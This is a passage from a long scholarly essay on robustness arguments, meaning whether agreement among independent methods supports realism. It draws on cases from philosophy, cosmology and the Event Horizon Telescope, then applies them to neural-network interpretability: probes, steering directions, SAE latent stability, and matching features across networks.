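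Retraining an SAE with a different seed can reveal that a latent was a random result of the first seed, but it can't reveal a systematic mistake that all SAEs make, because the retrained SAE will make it too.

### When separate clues point the wrong way

Stegenga and Menon use an invented murder case to show that methods need more than *ontic independence*, their term for relying on different materials, theories or physical processes. Many philosophers have thought ontic independence was enough.

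Half of a detective's suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues lower the probability to 33%.

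The problem is that the two traits are related differently in the two groups. Neither test has gone wrong, and analysing hair has little in common with typing blood. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common in science. They argue that independence depends on the hypothesis under test as well as on the instruments.

Stegenga and Menon therefore propose a stricter standard. Each report must support the hypothesis on its own, and the reports must be conditionally independent, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Two reports that meet this standard always support the hypothesis more strongly together than either does alone. But they warn that experimenters often can't tell whether their evidence meets it, and that raising a hypothesis's probability is far from enough to justify realism.

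The warning about realism seems overstated when there are many good reports. Ten of them together can have a Bayes factor of 10 million, and although an instrumentalist may still decline to believe in the feature, weak evidence would not be the reason. A more serious problem is that it is hard to know whether the standard is met. A 5% chance of a shared fault reduced the Bayes factor from 10 million to 20, and researchers seldom know such a probability to within a few percentage points.

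### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that even conditional independence is the wrong standard, because good evidence often fails to meet it. In 1827, Robert Brown first noticed what is now called Brownian movement in the pollen of one plant. He then saw it in pollen from other plants, and later in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. If movements within the liquid had not been the cause, the cause might have been some vital force in pollen, and seeing one kind of pollen move would have made it more likely that the next kind would move too. The observations were therefore not conditionally independent, but they were still useful.

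Schupbach's explanation is that each new observation could rule out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. If the cause was something peculiar to the first plant, other pollen should have stayed still. If it was a vital force, the Sphinx fragment should have stayed still. More exactly, a new determination supports hypothesis H under these conditions:

1. Earlier determinations have all detected the same result.
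2. H explains these detections, but so does a rival, H′.
3. H and H′ compete, either because they can't both be true or because accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain.
4. H makes it nearly certain that the new determination will also detect the result, while H′ makes it nearly certain that it won't.
5. The new determination detects the result.

A new determination supports H more when the rival it eliminates was more credible. Suppose that H has a probability of 50%, H′ has 40%, and all other explanations together have 10%. If the new determination eliminates H′, the probability of H rises to at least 50/60, or 83%. If H′ had started at only 1%, and the other explanations predicted the new result as well as H did, eliminating H′ would raise H only to 50.5%.

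This account explains the case of the ten determinations with a shared fault. The fault could be why they agree, and an eleventh determination can rule that out only if it doesn't have the fault. The account also explains why a small difference between determinations may be enough. Brown observed both pollen and minerals in similar water under a microscope, but they differed in the one respect that mattered for the vital-force theory.

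Like Achinstein's reading of Perrin, this account covers only rival explanations that someone has thought of. To guard against the rest, it still makes sense to use methods that differ in as many ways as possible, because an unknown fault is less likely to affect them all. Schupbach would not count this general variety as relevant diversity, but it can lower the probability of the "other explanations" in his calculation.

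### Models that can't all be right

Schupbach thinks his account applies equally well to agreement among models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that it fails when the models make incompatible assumptions about the same system. Suppose two models of an epidemic both predict that a treatment programme will wipe out the disease. The programme's success in the real world can't by itself explain what happens in a model. A full explanation would also have to include the fact that both models are adequate for this question, and not just by luck.

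Harris presents a dilemma. Someone who thinks at most one of the two models can be adequate, because their assumptions conflict, must assign zero probability to the explanation that both are. Someone who thinks the differences between the models don't matter will expect them to agree whether or not the prediction is true, so no rival explanation predicts disagreement.

Two imaginary rooms illustrate the problem. In Room A, only one person witnessed a murder, and the others can only guess who did it. In Room B, either everyone witnessed the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. A second matching answer is useful in Room A, even though the two people can't both be witnesses, but it is worthless in Room B because the first answer already determined it.

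Suppose Room A has ten people, the witness tells the truth, and the other nine guess independently among five suspects. If the first person accuses suspect 1, the Bayes factor for that suspect's guilt is about 1.6. It rises to 6 if the first five people all accuse suspect 1, and to 46 if the first nine do. If all ten agree, suspect 1 must be guilty, because one of the ten is the witness.

Harris concludes that in such cases it matters that the models agree, but not why. Room A supports this, but agreement in Room B was guaranteed, so the reason for agreement can't be ignored. Harris also argues that Schupbach's account fails for an investigator who doesn't know which room it is. This seems hasty, because the investigator could compare the hypothesis "this is Room B and they all saw suspect 1 do it" with the rival "this is Room A and the first person was guessing". If there are many suspects,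 a second matching answer is strong evidence against the rival.

Networks that differ only in seed are like the people in Room B, to the extent that their shared data and training would make them agree anyway. Networks trained on separately collected data are more like the people in Room A. Even if only one data set represents the world accurately, each additional network that agrees raises the probability that the agreeing networks include the one trained on that data set.

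Cosmology has examples of agreement that comes from the models themselves. *Validating the Universe in a Box* (Smeenk and Gallagher, 2020) discusses simulations of how dark matter clumps together under gravity. Several predict many more small companion galaxies than astronomers have found. But some programs weaken gravity at short distances to keep the calculation stable, and cosmologists often compare simulations over only a narrow range of such settings. Over a wider range, the excess may disappear. In another case, simulations agreed that the density of dark matter rises steeply towards the centre of a clump, but cosmologists showed that these simulations violated conservation of energy.

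Smeenk and Gallagher recommend finding and eliminating possible sources of error instead of relying on agreement. One way is to run a simulation on a simplified problem with a known exact solution. If the result doesn't match that solution, the fault is in the numerical method.

### One set of data, several images

The first image of a black hole's surroundings is a good test of these ideas because researchers varied nearly everything except the data. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that works as a single instrument, observed the centre of the galaxy M87 in April 2017. The image, published in 2019, shows a bright ring with a darker centre. The ring is about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly as large as an orange on the Moon would look from Earth.

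Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, ask why anyone should trust the telescope's image of a black hole. No other instrument could repeat the observation. Its network of telescopes also sampled so little of the incoming signal that infinitely many images would fit the data. Astronomers had to fill the gaps with software that makes assumptions about what the image should look like, and those assumptions might have produced the ring.

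To guard against this, the collaboration first gave one day's data to four teams and forbade them to communicate. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established method that builds an image out of bright points. The other two mainly used methods that search for an image that fits the data and has desirable properties, such as smoothness. All four teams produced a ring of about the same diameter, brighter in the south, though its thickness and some other details differed.

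The collaboration then tested three programs, one based on CLEAN and two on the other approach. It made artificial data from four known shapes: a ring, a crescent, a disk and a pair of blobs. It tried nearly 50,000 combinations of settings and kept the 2,100 or so that recovered the shapes well. When the programs reconstructed the disk with settings chosen from tests on the other shapes, the result still looked like a disk.

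With the best settings, all three programs produced a ring from the real data for each of four days. The collaboration blurred the sharper images to match the least sharp one, then averaged the three. Doboszewski and Elder describe this as giving up some precision for a more secure conclusion, since the blurring removes fine details that only some programs could recover.

The agreement rules out some errors much better than others:

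| Possible source of a false ring | Does the agreement rule it out? |
|---|---|
| One team's choices | Largely, because four separate teams found the ring |
| A quirk of one program | Largely, because CLEAN and the other methods work so differently |
| A general tendency to produce rings | Largely, but because of the tests on other shapes, not because of the agreement alone |
| Expectations that all the astronomers shared | Only partly, because the teams had similar training |
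| A wrong estimate of the region's total brightness | Only partly, because all three programs used such an estimate, although the collaboration tried a range of values |
| A fault in the telescopes or in the calibration of the data | No, because everyone used the same observations |

As with Dietrich and List's jurors, a hundred more teams would have made it clearer what the data support, but could not have revealed a fault in the data. To check for such faults, the collaboration compared observations from different days and two frequency bands, calibrated the data in several ways, and tested whether the ring still appeared when it left out a telescope. It also made images of more familiar objects. Similarly, applying several methods to one stored set of activations can expose mistakes in the analysis, but not in how the activations were recorded.

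The philosopher Galina Weinstein has objected that at most one imaging program can be right. If the right one is a fourth program that would show no dark centre, then we learn nothing from the agreement of the other three. Doboszewski and Elder reply that the programs are more like instruments, several of which can be reliable, than like competing descriptions of a black hole, only one of which can be true. The reply seems right, and the tests on artificial data make Weinstein's scenario harder to believe. Her fourth program would have to recover the known shapes as well as the others do and still disagree with them about M87. Such a program may exist, since so many images fit the data, but the agreement of three very different programs makes it less likely.

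## Applying several methods to one network

The closest counterpart to Perrin's argument is to study one feature in one fixed set of weights with several methods and see whether the results agree. Such agreement bears on conclusion A, that the feature is a real part of this network's computation.

### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a network that classifies photographs. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different orientation. Many researchers doubted that such neurons detect what they appear to, so Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, offered seven arguments:

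| Argument | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualisation | Adjusted an image until the neuron fired strongly | The image filled with curves |
| 2. Dataset examples | Collected the photographs that make the neuron fire most | Curves at the expected orientation |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Drew curves with many orientations and backgrounds | The neuron fires only near its own orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners |
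| 4. Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that make the neuron fire | As one neuron stops firing, the neuron for the next orientation starts |
| 5. Implementation | Read the weights that lead into the neuron | An algorithm that builds curves from lines and simpler curves |
| 6. Use | Read the weights that lead out of it | Later neurons use it to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| 7. Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights by hand | The handmade neurons behave much like the originals |

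The seven methods provide roughly two lines of evidence, one from activity and one from weights, rather than seven independent determinations. The first four all test what makes a neuron fire, and the fourth reuses photographs from the second. The fifth and sixth use the weights, but nobody can recognise a curve-detecting algorithm in a grid of weights without knowing what the neighbouring neurons respond to, which researchers usually find out by methods like the first four. The seventh grew out of the fifth, so the two are not what Coko calls genetically independent. The seventh is still a real test, because a mistaken reading of the weights would probably have produced a circuit that did something else.

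All seven arguments assume that the single neuron is the right unit and rely on a person to decide what counts as a curve. None involves switching the neurons off to see how the network's classifications change.

The case is persuasive anyway, partly because the same methods don't always give such tidy results. They show that one neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers also found neurons they had not expected, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, so their expectations can't explain everything they found. Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause the curve detectors to fire, but did not rule out some rare second stimulus. The follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, denies that the neurons have any meaningful secondary function.

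### Four ways to find a direction

Researchers who apply different methods to a single neuron know they are studying the same object. This is harder to establish for a feature in a language model, which is usually a direction, because each method has to find its own direction.

The simplest method is to take the *difference of class means*. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, averages the activation vectors in each class, and subtracts one average from the other:

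Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This assumes that the two sets of texts differ, on average, in that property and nothing else.

A *probe* uses the same labelled texts, but also takes into account how much the vectors vary within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a version with an exact formula, the Fisher discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance within the classes. The formula gives little weight to directions in which the texts vary a lot for other reasons. Treating w as the network's own direction assumes that the network uses whatever best separates the classes.

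Suppose the class averages differ by 1 on each of two neurons, but the variance within the classes is 9 on the first neuron and 1 on the second. The difference of means is (1, 1), and the probe's direction is (1/9, 1), about 39° away. The probe is the better detector because it separates the classes by 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for the difference of means. But neither direction is a mistake, and multiplying the probe's direction by the within-class covariance Σ gives the difference of means. An angle between the two directions therefore doesn't by itself show that the methods give conflicting results about the network.

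An SAE is trained without labels, but it assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. Researchers often use labels afterwards to search thousands of latents for the one that best fits a property.

The fourth method is to *optimise an intervention*. The researcher adds an arbitrary vector to the activations, then repeatedly adjusts it to make the desired output more probable. This assumes that the output is a good sign of the property and that the optimised intervention resembles something the network does on its own. The second assumption may be false, since an intervention can activate pathways that are normally inactive.

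Even if these four methods were perfect, they could return different directions because they measure different things, whereas Perrin's methods, if perfect, would all have returned the same N. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the statistical term *estimand* for the quantity a method targets. A probe's estimand is how well one can read a property from the activations, and an intervention's is how much changing the activations alters the output.

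### How far apart the directions are

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared three of these methods on one concept, whether a small model declines a question it can't answer or confidently makes something up. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and looked for the direction behind this difference with a probe, an SAE latent and an optimised intervention. The three directions were between 50° and 81° apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16). The probe was 63° from the difference of means (a cosine of 0.45).

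These numbers are far above chance, even though they look low. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Kazei's 2,048 dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 would be 32 times the typical size, and the probability of reaching it by chance is below 1 in 10²⁵⁰. Searching a large dictionary for the best match hardly changes this, because the closest of 131,072 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07.

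Real activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions, however. If most of the variation lay in 100 dimensions, unrelated directions within those 100 would typically have cosines of 0.1. A fairer baseline comes from shuffling the labels, rerunning each method and measuring how well the resulting directions match.

Two methods can agree more closely than chance would predict and still share an error. Suppose that all the Arabic texts in a labelled set come from news sites and none of the other texts do. Suppose also that the network has separate directions for Arabic script and for news, at right angles and equally strong. The difference of means is then the sum of the two directions. If the remaining variation is the same in every direction, the probe finds that same sum. The two results have a cosine of 1 with each other, but both are 45° away from the direction for Arabic script.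 An SAE trained on more varied text might reveal the mistake by learning two latents, each with a cosine of 0.71 to the supposed Arabic direction.

In Kazei's labels, all 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, but 156 of the 402 wrong answers concerned earlier events. A method trained on these labels could partly learn to detect questions about recent events. Kazei therefore also tested a probe on the recent questions alone.

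The three directions were more similar in their effects than in their angles. Pushing the activations along any of them turned most made-up answers into replies that opened like a refusal. But only about a third of these replies became real refusals, and Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the opening words without changing the activations. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers intact. So the three methods converged on something that affects how the reply begins, which is narrower than whether the model knows the answer.

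Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three larger models. They built a series of directions ranging from a probe to the difference of means, and compared pushes that had equal side effects on unrelated text. The best probes ranked a random text with the property above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. The best directions for changing the output were always closer to the difference of means than to the probe. For truthfulness, a push along the best probe had 21–64% of the effect of a push along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

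Interventions can also have an effect by chance. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed the models towards "unknown", the models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions they had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently. A random push with the same side effect produced an increase of 1 to 9 points.

Some of the disagreement between directions found by different methods is noise. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) divides labelled examples into halves with different topics and computes a direction from each. For English examples in one model, the two differences of means had a cosine of 0.72, while the two probes had a cosine of 0.18. The comparison favours the difference of means, because the researchers chose layers where it was most consistent. Even if both methods estimated exactly the same direction, each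 from a separate half of the data and with independent errors, the expected cosine between their results would be only about √(0.72 × 0.18), or 0.36.

A probe's direction also depends on its settings. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) varied the penalty on large coefficients when training a probe for truth. The probe was 98–100% accurate on its training data at every penalty strength tested, but the features it relied on changed with the penalty, so the paper left it out of the main analysis.

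A probe's direction also doesn't always correspond to one latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares a sentiment probe in Gemma 2 2B with a ranked list of SAE latents. Cosine similarity to the probe drops steeply down the list, but some low-ranked latents are still close to it. The suggested reason is *feature splitting*, in which an SAE divides one broad concept among several narrower latents.

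Several successful tests can also support a claim less than they appear to. Researchers often cite three results together as evidence that a few dimensions carry a concept: pushing along a direction changes the output, erasing the direction removes the concept, and a search finds a small set of dimensions that carries the effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that only the search tests how many dimensions are involved. Erasing one direction could succeed whether the mechanism occupied one dimension or eight.

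### Training the dictionary again

Because an SAE learns without labels, it could be a valuable check on a probe. But two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their latents when they differed only in random seed (reported in Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*). Leask and colleagues (2025) varied the dictionary size and argued that, because the latents change with it, latents are not the basic units of a network (reported in Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*).

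Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, thought this pessimism premature and called on researchers to report consistency routinely. To measure it, they paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall match, then averaged the cosines, ignoring signs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token, scored highest, at about 0.80. The average cosine between paired latents was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequently active ones.

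A mean cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents are shared. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each type of SAE to maximise this score, which might explain why their results conflict with Paulo and Belrose's. Lim and colleagues report that Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs more dependent on the seed than an older type with the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found them more consistent.

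Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds to see how often individual latents reappeared. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents mostly responded to superficial things such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their rarity.

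The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region, so the latents were not simply noise. Similarly, two people could map the same tabletop with different axes, one using lines parallel to the edges and the other using the diagonals. A realist could therefore claim that the region is real but the individual directions are not, which is close to what philosophers call structural realism.

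Lim and colleagues trained SAEs from three random seeds on Pythia-70m, a small model, and called a latent stable if both other runs had a match. The stable share was 64% when the SAE could use 64 latents per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The model has only 512 dimensions at that layer, so a description with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and the 3% figure is weak evidence about sparse features. Stable latents and their matches were also active on mostly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 in the first two settings. No latents matched when the researchers randomly rotated one dictionary, so chance does not explain the matches.

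The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, though reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents stabilize, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are the right ones.

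The strongest results for realists come from changing the size of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues predicted from their theory of atomic features that larger SAEs would keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. When they changed the training texts instead, 26–59% of directions matched. At most 15% matched with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, so similar data alone can't explain the agreement.

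Peng and colleagues also predicted that a feature lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. In one example, the match for "begins with the letter a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents per text. At least some splitting may therefore come from forcing an SAE to be too sparse.

### Repeating a method and replacing it

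A latent that reappears in 95 further runs with new seeds didn't arise just because of its original seed. But all 96 runs use the same data and training objective, and all assume that activations are sums of a few directions. A flaw in any of these can cause the same error in every run. New seeds therefore test whether a result is repeatable, but they don't provide an independent way to find the feature.

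Some features never occur without another, as "dog" never occurs without "animal". An SAE can describe a text about a dog more sparsely with one latent for the combination than with two separate ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) notes that, in the simplest case of this kind, the optimal solution to the SAE's training objective is known to merge the two features. If every seed found that solution, all the runs would learn the same wrong features.

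In practice, training may not find the best solution. Plascencia generated data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions and trained 200 SAEs under ten settings. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. The median cosine between a true feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the settings, and the SAEs used 10 to 28 times too many latents. The failure was highly repeatable. Plascencia used the older type of SAE. On an easier problem with only 16 features, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for the older type.

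Poor repeatability doesn't show that an SAE has failed. When Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 latents to represent 80 true features, the learned features matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. Because the SAEs had more latents than they needed, each run could learn different but equally good copies of the true features.

A different kind of test can catch errors that repetition misses. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network with known features and looked for SAE latents whose directions matched them with a cosine of at least 0.90. By the usual standard, the SAE had found 22 features. When Bal intervened on the matching latents in a poorly trained SAE, removing 17 of the 22 had no effect, because they were never active when their feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, the same was true of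 2 of the 22.

The toy network sometimes stores two features in opposite directions along the same line. The usual comparison ignores signs, so a latent for one feature is also a near-perfect match for the other, even though the latent is never active for that second feature. Removing the latent doesn't affect the second feature, but pushing the network's activations along the latent's line can still produce it. In a published SAE for GPT-2, Bal found matches for 7 of 83 concepts, and 1 of the 7 was inert. These numbers are small, but they show why a matching direction and a successful push are not enough to establish that a latent tracks a feature.

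### Many explanations of one small network

Even a successful intervention may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check the possibilities systematically. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and then that they aren't both true, or checking whether only the first is true and then whether only the second is.

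The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give every correct answer on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, more than 45,000 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' values with values from a different input and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

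Many of the circuits probably overlap, so the totals exaggerate the variety. Stronger evidence of variety is that two algorithms with different intermediate steps passed the same causal test. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

If each of two methods accepts thousands of explanations, a researcher has a good chance of finding one that satisfies both, so their agreement on it is weak evidence for it. Perrin didn't have this problem, because each of his equations, with its measurements, gave a single value of Avogadro's number.

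XOR is an extreme case, though, because it has only four possible inputs, and a language model handles vastly more. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale needs to show why.

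### Can better methods narrow the choice?

A realist about the network's own units, unlike an instrumentalist, needs a way to choose between these explanations. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. They suggest stricter causal criteria that require an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also recommend testing explanations against several criteria, which is close to Wimsatt's advice.

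For SAEs, one reply is a theorem that Song and colleagues cite about dictionaries in which no two different combinations of k latents produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries both describe suitable data exactly with k latents at a time, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their entries. A dictionary can therefore be unique even when it has far more latents than dimensions.

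The catch is in "suitable data". For a dictionary of n latents, the theorem uses a set of

k × C(n, k)²

examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. With 16 latents and 3 active at once, that is 940,800. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs did well on this problem with only 50,000 examples, so the full number clearly isn't necessary in practice. But with 16,384 latents and 64 active at once, the formula gives more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. At that size, the theorem can't tell researchers whether the data they actually have are enough.

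Ghosh and colleagues list four conditions under which SAEs trained on different amounts of data would end up with the same latents. The runs must share an objective, the samples must represent the same population, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique. More data helps make the samples representative, but it can't make the best solution unique. Plascencia's experiment suggests that training can also fail to approach the best solution. Peng and colleagues' results are encouraging because their theory implied that features would persist across dictionary sizes, and most did. But all their dictionaries came from SAEs, so the results don't show that another method would find the same features.

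Joshi and colleagues say that evidence can only narrow the possible explanations to those that fit every test of the system so far. No amount of looking and weighing will distinguish a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, but a magnet will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, retraining on those texts can't show whether a network represents them separately, however many times it is repeated. Researchers would need texts in which one changes and the other doesn't.

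## Measuring whether different networks share features

A researcher can measure the angle between directions that two methods find in the same network, but directions in different networks have no such angle. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two of them along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's behavior unchanged. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons. Researchers therefore need a way to match parts of one network to parts of the other before they can say that both have a feature.

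Nearly every procedure starts by giving both networks the same inputs, because photograph 12 is the same photograph for both.

### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks to classify photographs, using the same architecture and data but different random seeds. All four reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. Li and colleagues then correlated the activity of every neuron in each layer of one network with that of every neuron in the same layer of a second.

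Neurons in two networks can be paired by giving each neuron in the first network its *best match*, the neuron in the second that correlates with it most, even if several neurons end up with the same partner. *One-to-one matching* instead uses every neuron once and maximises the total correlation. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs one of the six with an almost unrelated neuron.

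Many neurons in the first network had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5:

| Layer | Neurons without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Mutual information, a more general measure of dependence than correlation, gave much the same pairs, so using correlation doesn't seem to be the reason for the low figures.

Individual neurons recur even less often in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in random seed. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four networks, measured over 100 million tokens. They subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons from the same layers, and averaged the differences. The mixtures carry roughly the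 same information as the neurons, so the subtraction shows whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions do.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, beat the baseline by more than 0.5. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger networks may have fewer such neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small. They acknowledge that no threshold is principled, so the 1.3% figure partly reflects the choice of 0.5.

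The few neurons that did recur usually had a good match in all four of the other networks, not just one. Most also had a clear interpretation, such as "the previous token contains a comma" or "this is a medical text". *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early in training, over 80% of them persisted into later stages, and ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse. So there is evidence both that the models use these neurons (conclusion A) and that the neurons recur (conclusion B).

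### How superposition can hide agreement

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) point out in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that two networks can have the same features but mix them differently, which can make their neurons match poorly. Suppose one network gives each feature its own neuron, while a neuron in the other combines three features equally. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best correlation between that neuron and any neuron in the first network is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n features in the mixture, it is 1/√n. At five features it is about 0.45, so the neuron falls below a threshold of 0.5 even though both networks represent the same features.

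Longon and colleagues checked this with toy networks that had to store 64 known features in 32 neurons or fewer. Two networks with different seeds learned many of the same features but arranged them differently, and almost no neuron had a match above 0.5. In the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, comparing SAE latents instead of neurons raised the agreement sharply.

The results for real image classifiers were less uniform. SAE latents agreed better than neurons in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network, but less well in a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suspect that this middle layer had little superposition to undo, so the SAEs mostly added errors. They also acknowledge that SAEs might create some of the extra agreement rather than uncover it.

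### The best of 32,768 matches

SAEs also supply many more candidates, which makes chance matches more likely. Suppose a latent in one network is unrelated to every latent in another, and a researcher compares them on 100 independent inputs. Its correlation with any given latent will usually be within about 0.1 of zero. But the researcher searches a dictionary of 32,768 latents and keeps the highest correlation, which will typically be about 0.40 even if all the activations are Gaussian noise. The same is true of every other latent, so two unrelated dictionaries would have an average best match of about 0.40.

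| Independent inputs | Typical size of one chance correlation | Typical best of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With 100 inputs, over 99% of unrelated latents would have a match above a threshold of 0.35, but only about 0.2% would have one above 0.5.

The remedy is to shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its activations for input 1 line up with the other network's activations for, say, input 58. Any real correspondence disappears, but the number of candidates stays the same. The researcher repeats the *whole search* on many shuffled versions and finds the cutoff that only 5% of the best matches exceed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, then rescale the observed score:

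calibrated score = (observed score − cutoff) / (1 − cutoff)

Any match below the cutoff counts as zero. In the example, the cutoff is about 0.45, so a best match of 0.60 becomes 0.27. Shuffling without repeating the search would give the cutoff for a single pair, about 0.17, and practically every unrelated latent would pass.

Neighbouring tokens are not independent inputs, so a researcher should shuffle whole passages instead of single tokens. Still, best-match inflation can't explain the correlation of 0.91 between Bricken and colleagues' two Arabic latents. They used about 41 million tokens, and even if only one in a thousand were independent, the highest of 4,096 chance correlations would typically be about 0.02. Best-match inflation is mainly a problem for comparisons on small samples, and for latents so rare that even a large sample contains few examples of them.

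A large sample does not make up for a poor threshold. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-70m with Mamba-130m, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of looking back at it. Over 10 million tokens, they scored each pair of latents by *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They matched each of the 12,288 Mamba latents to the highest-scoring of 32,768 Pythia latents, and reported that 99.98% were "aligned", meaning that they scored above 0.35.

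The highest score was only 0.41. Two latents that are active equally often and score 0.41 share 58% of their active tokens. A pair can also get a similar score without any shared meaning. For example, a Mamba latent active on 38% of tokens will score 0.38 against any Pythia latent active on every token. Shuffling would reveal this, because the score would stay at 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the threshold from the observed scores and had no chance baseline. They suggest scoring random pairs in future, but that would not be enough, since each reported score is the best of 32,768. Without a baseline, the 99.98% is very weak evidence that the two models share features.

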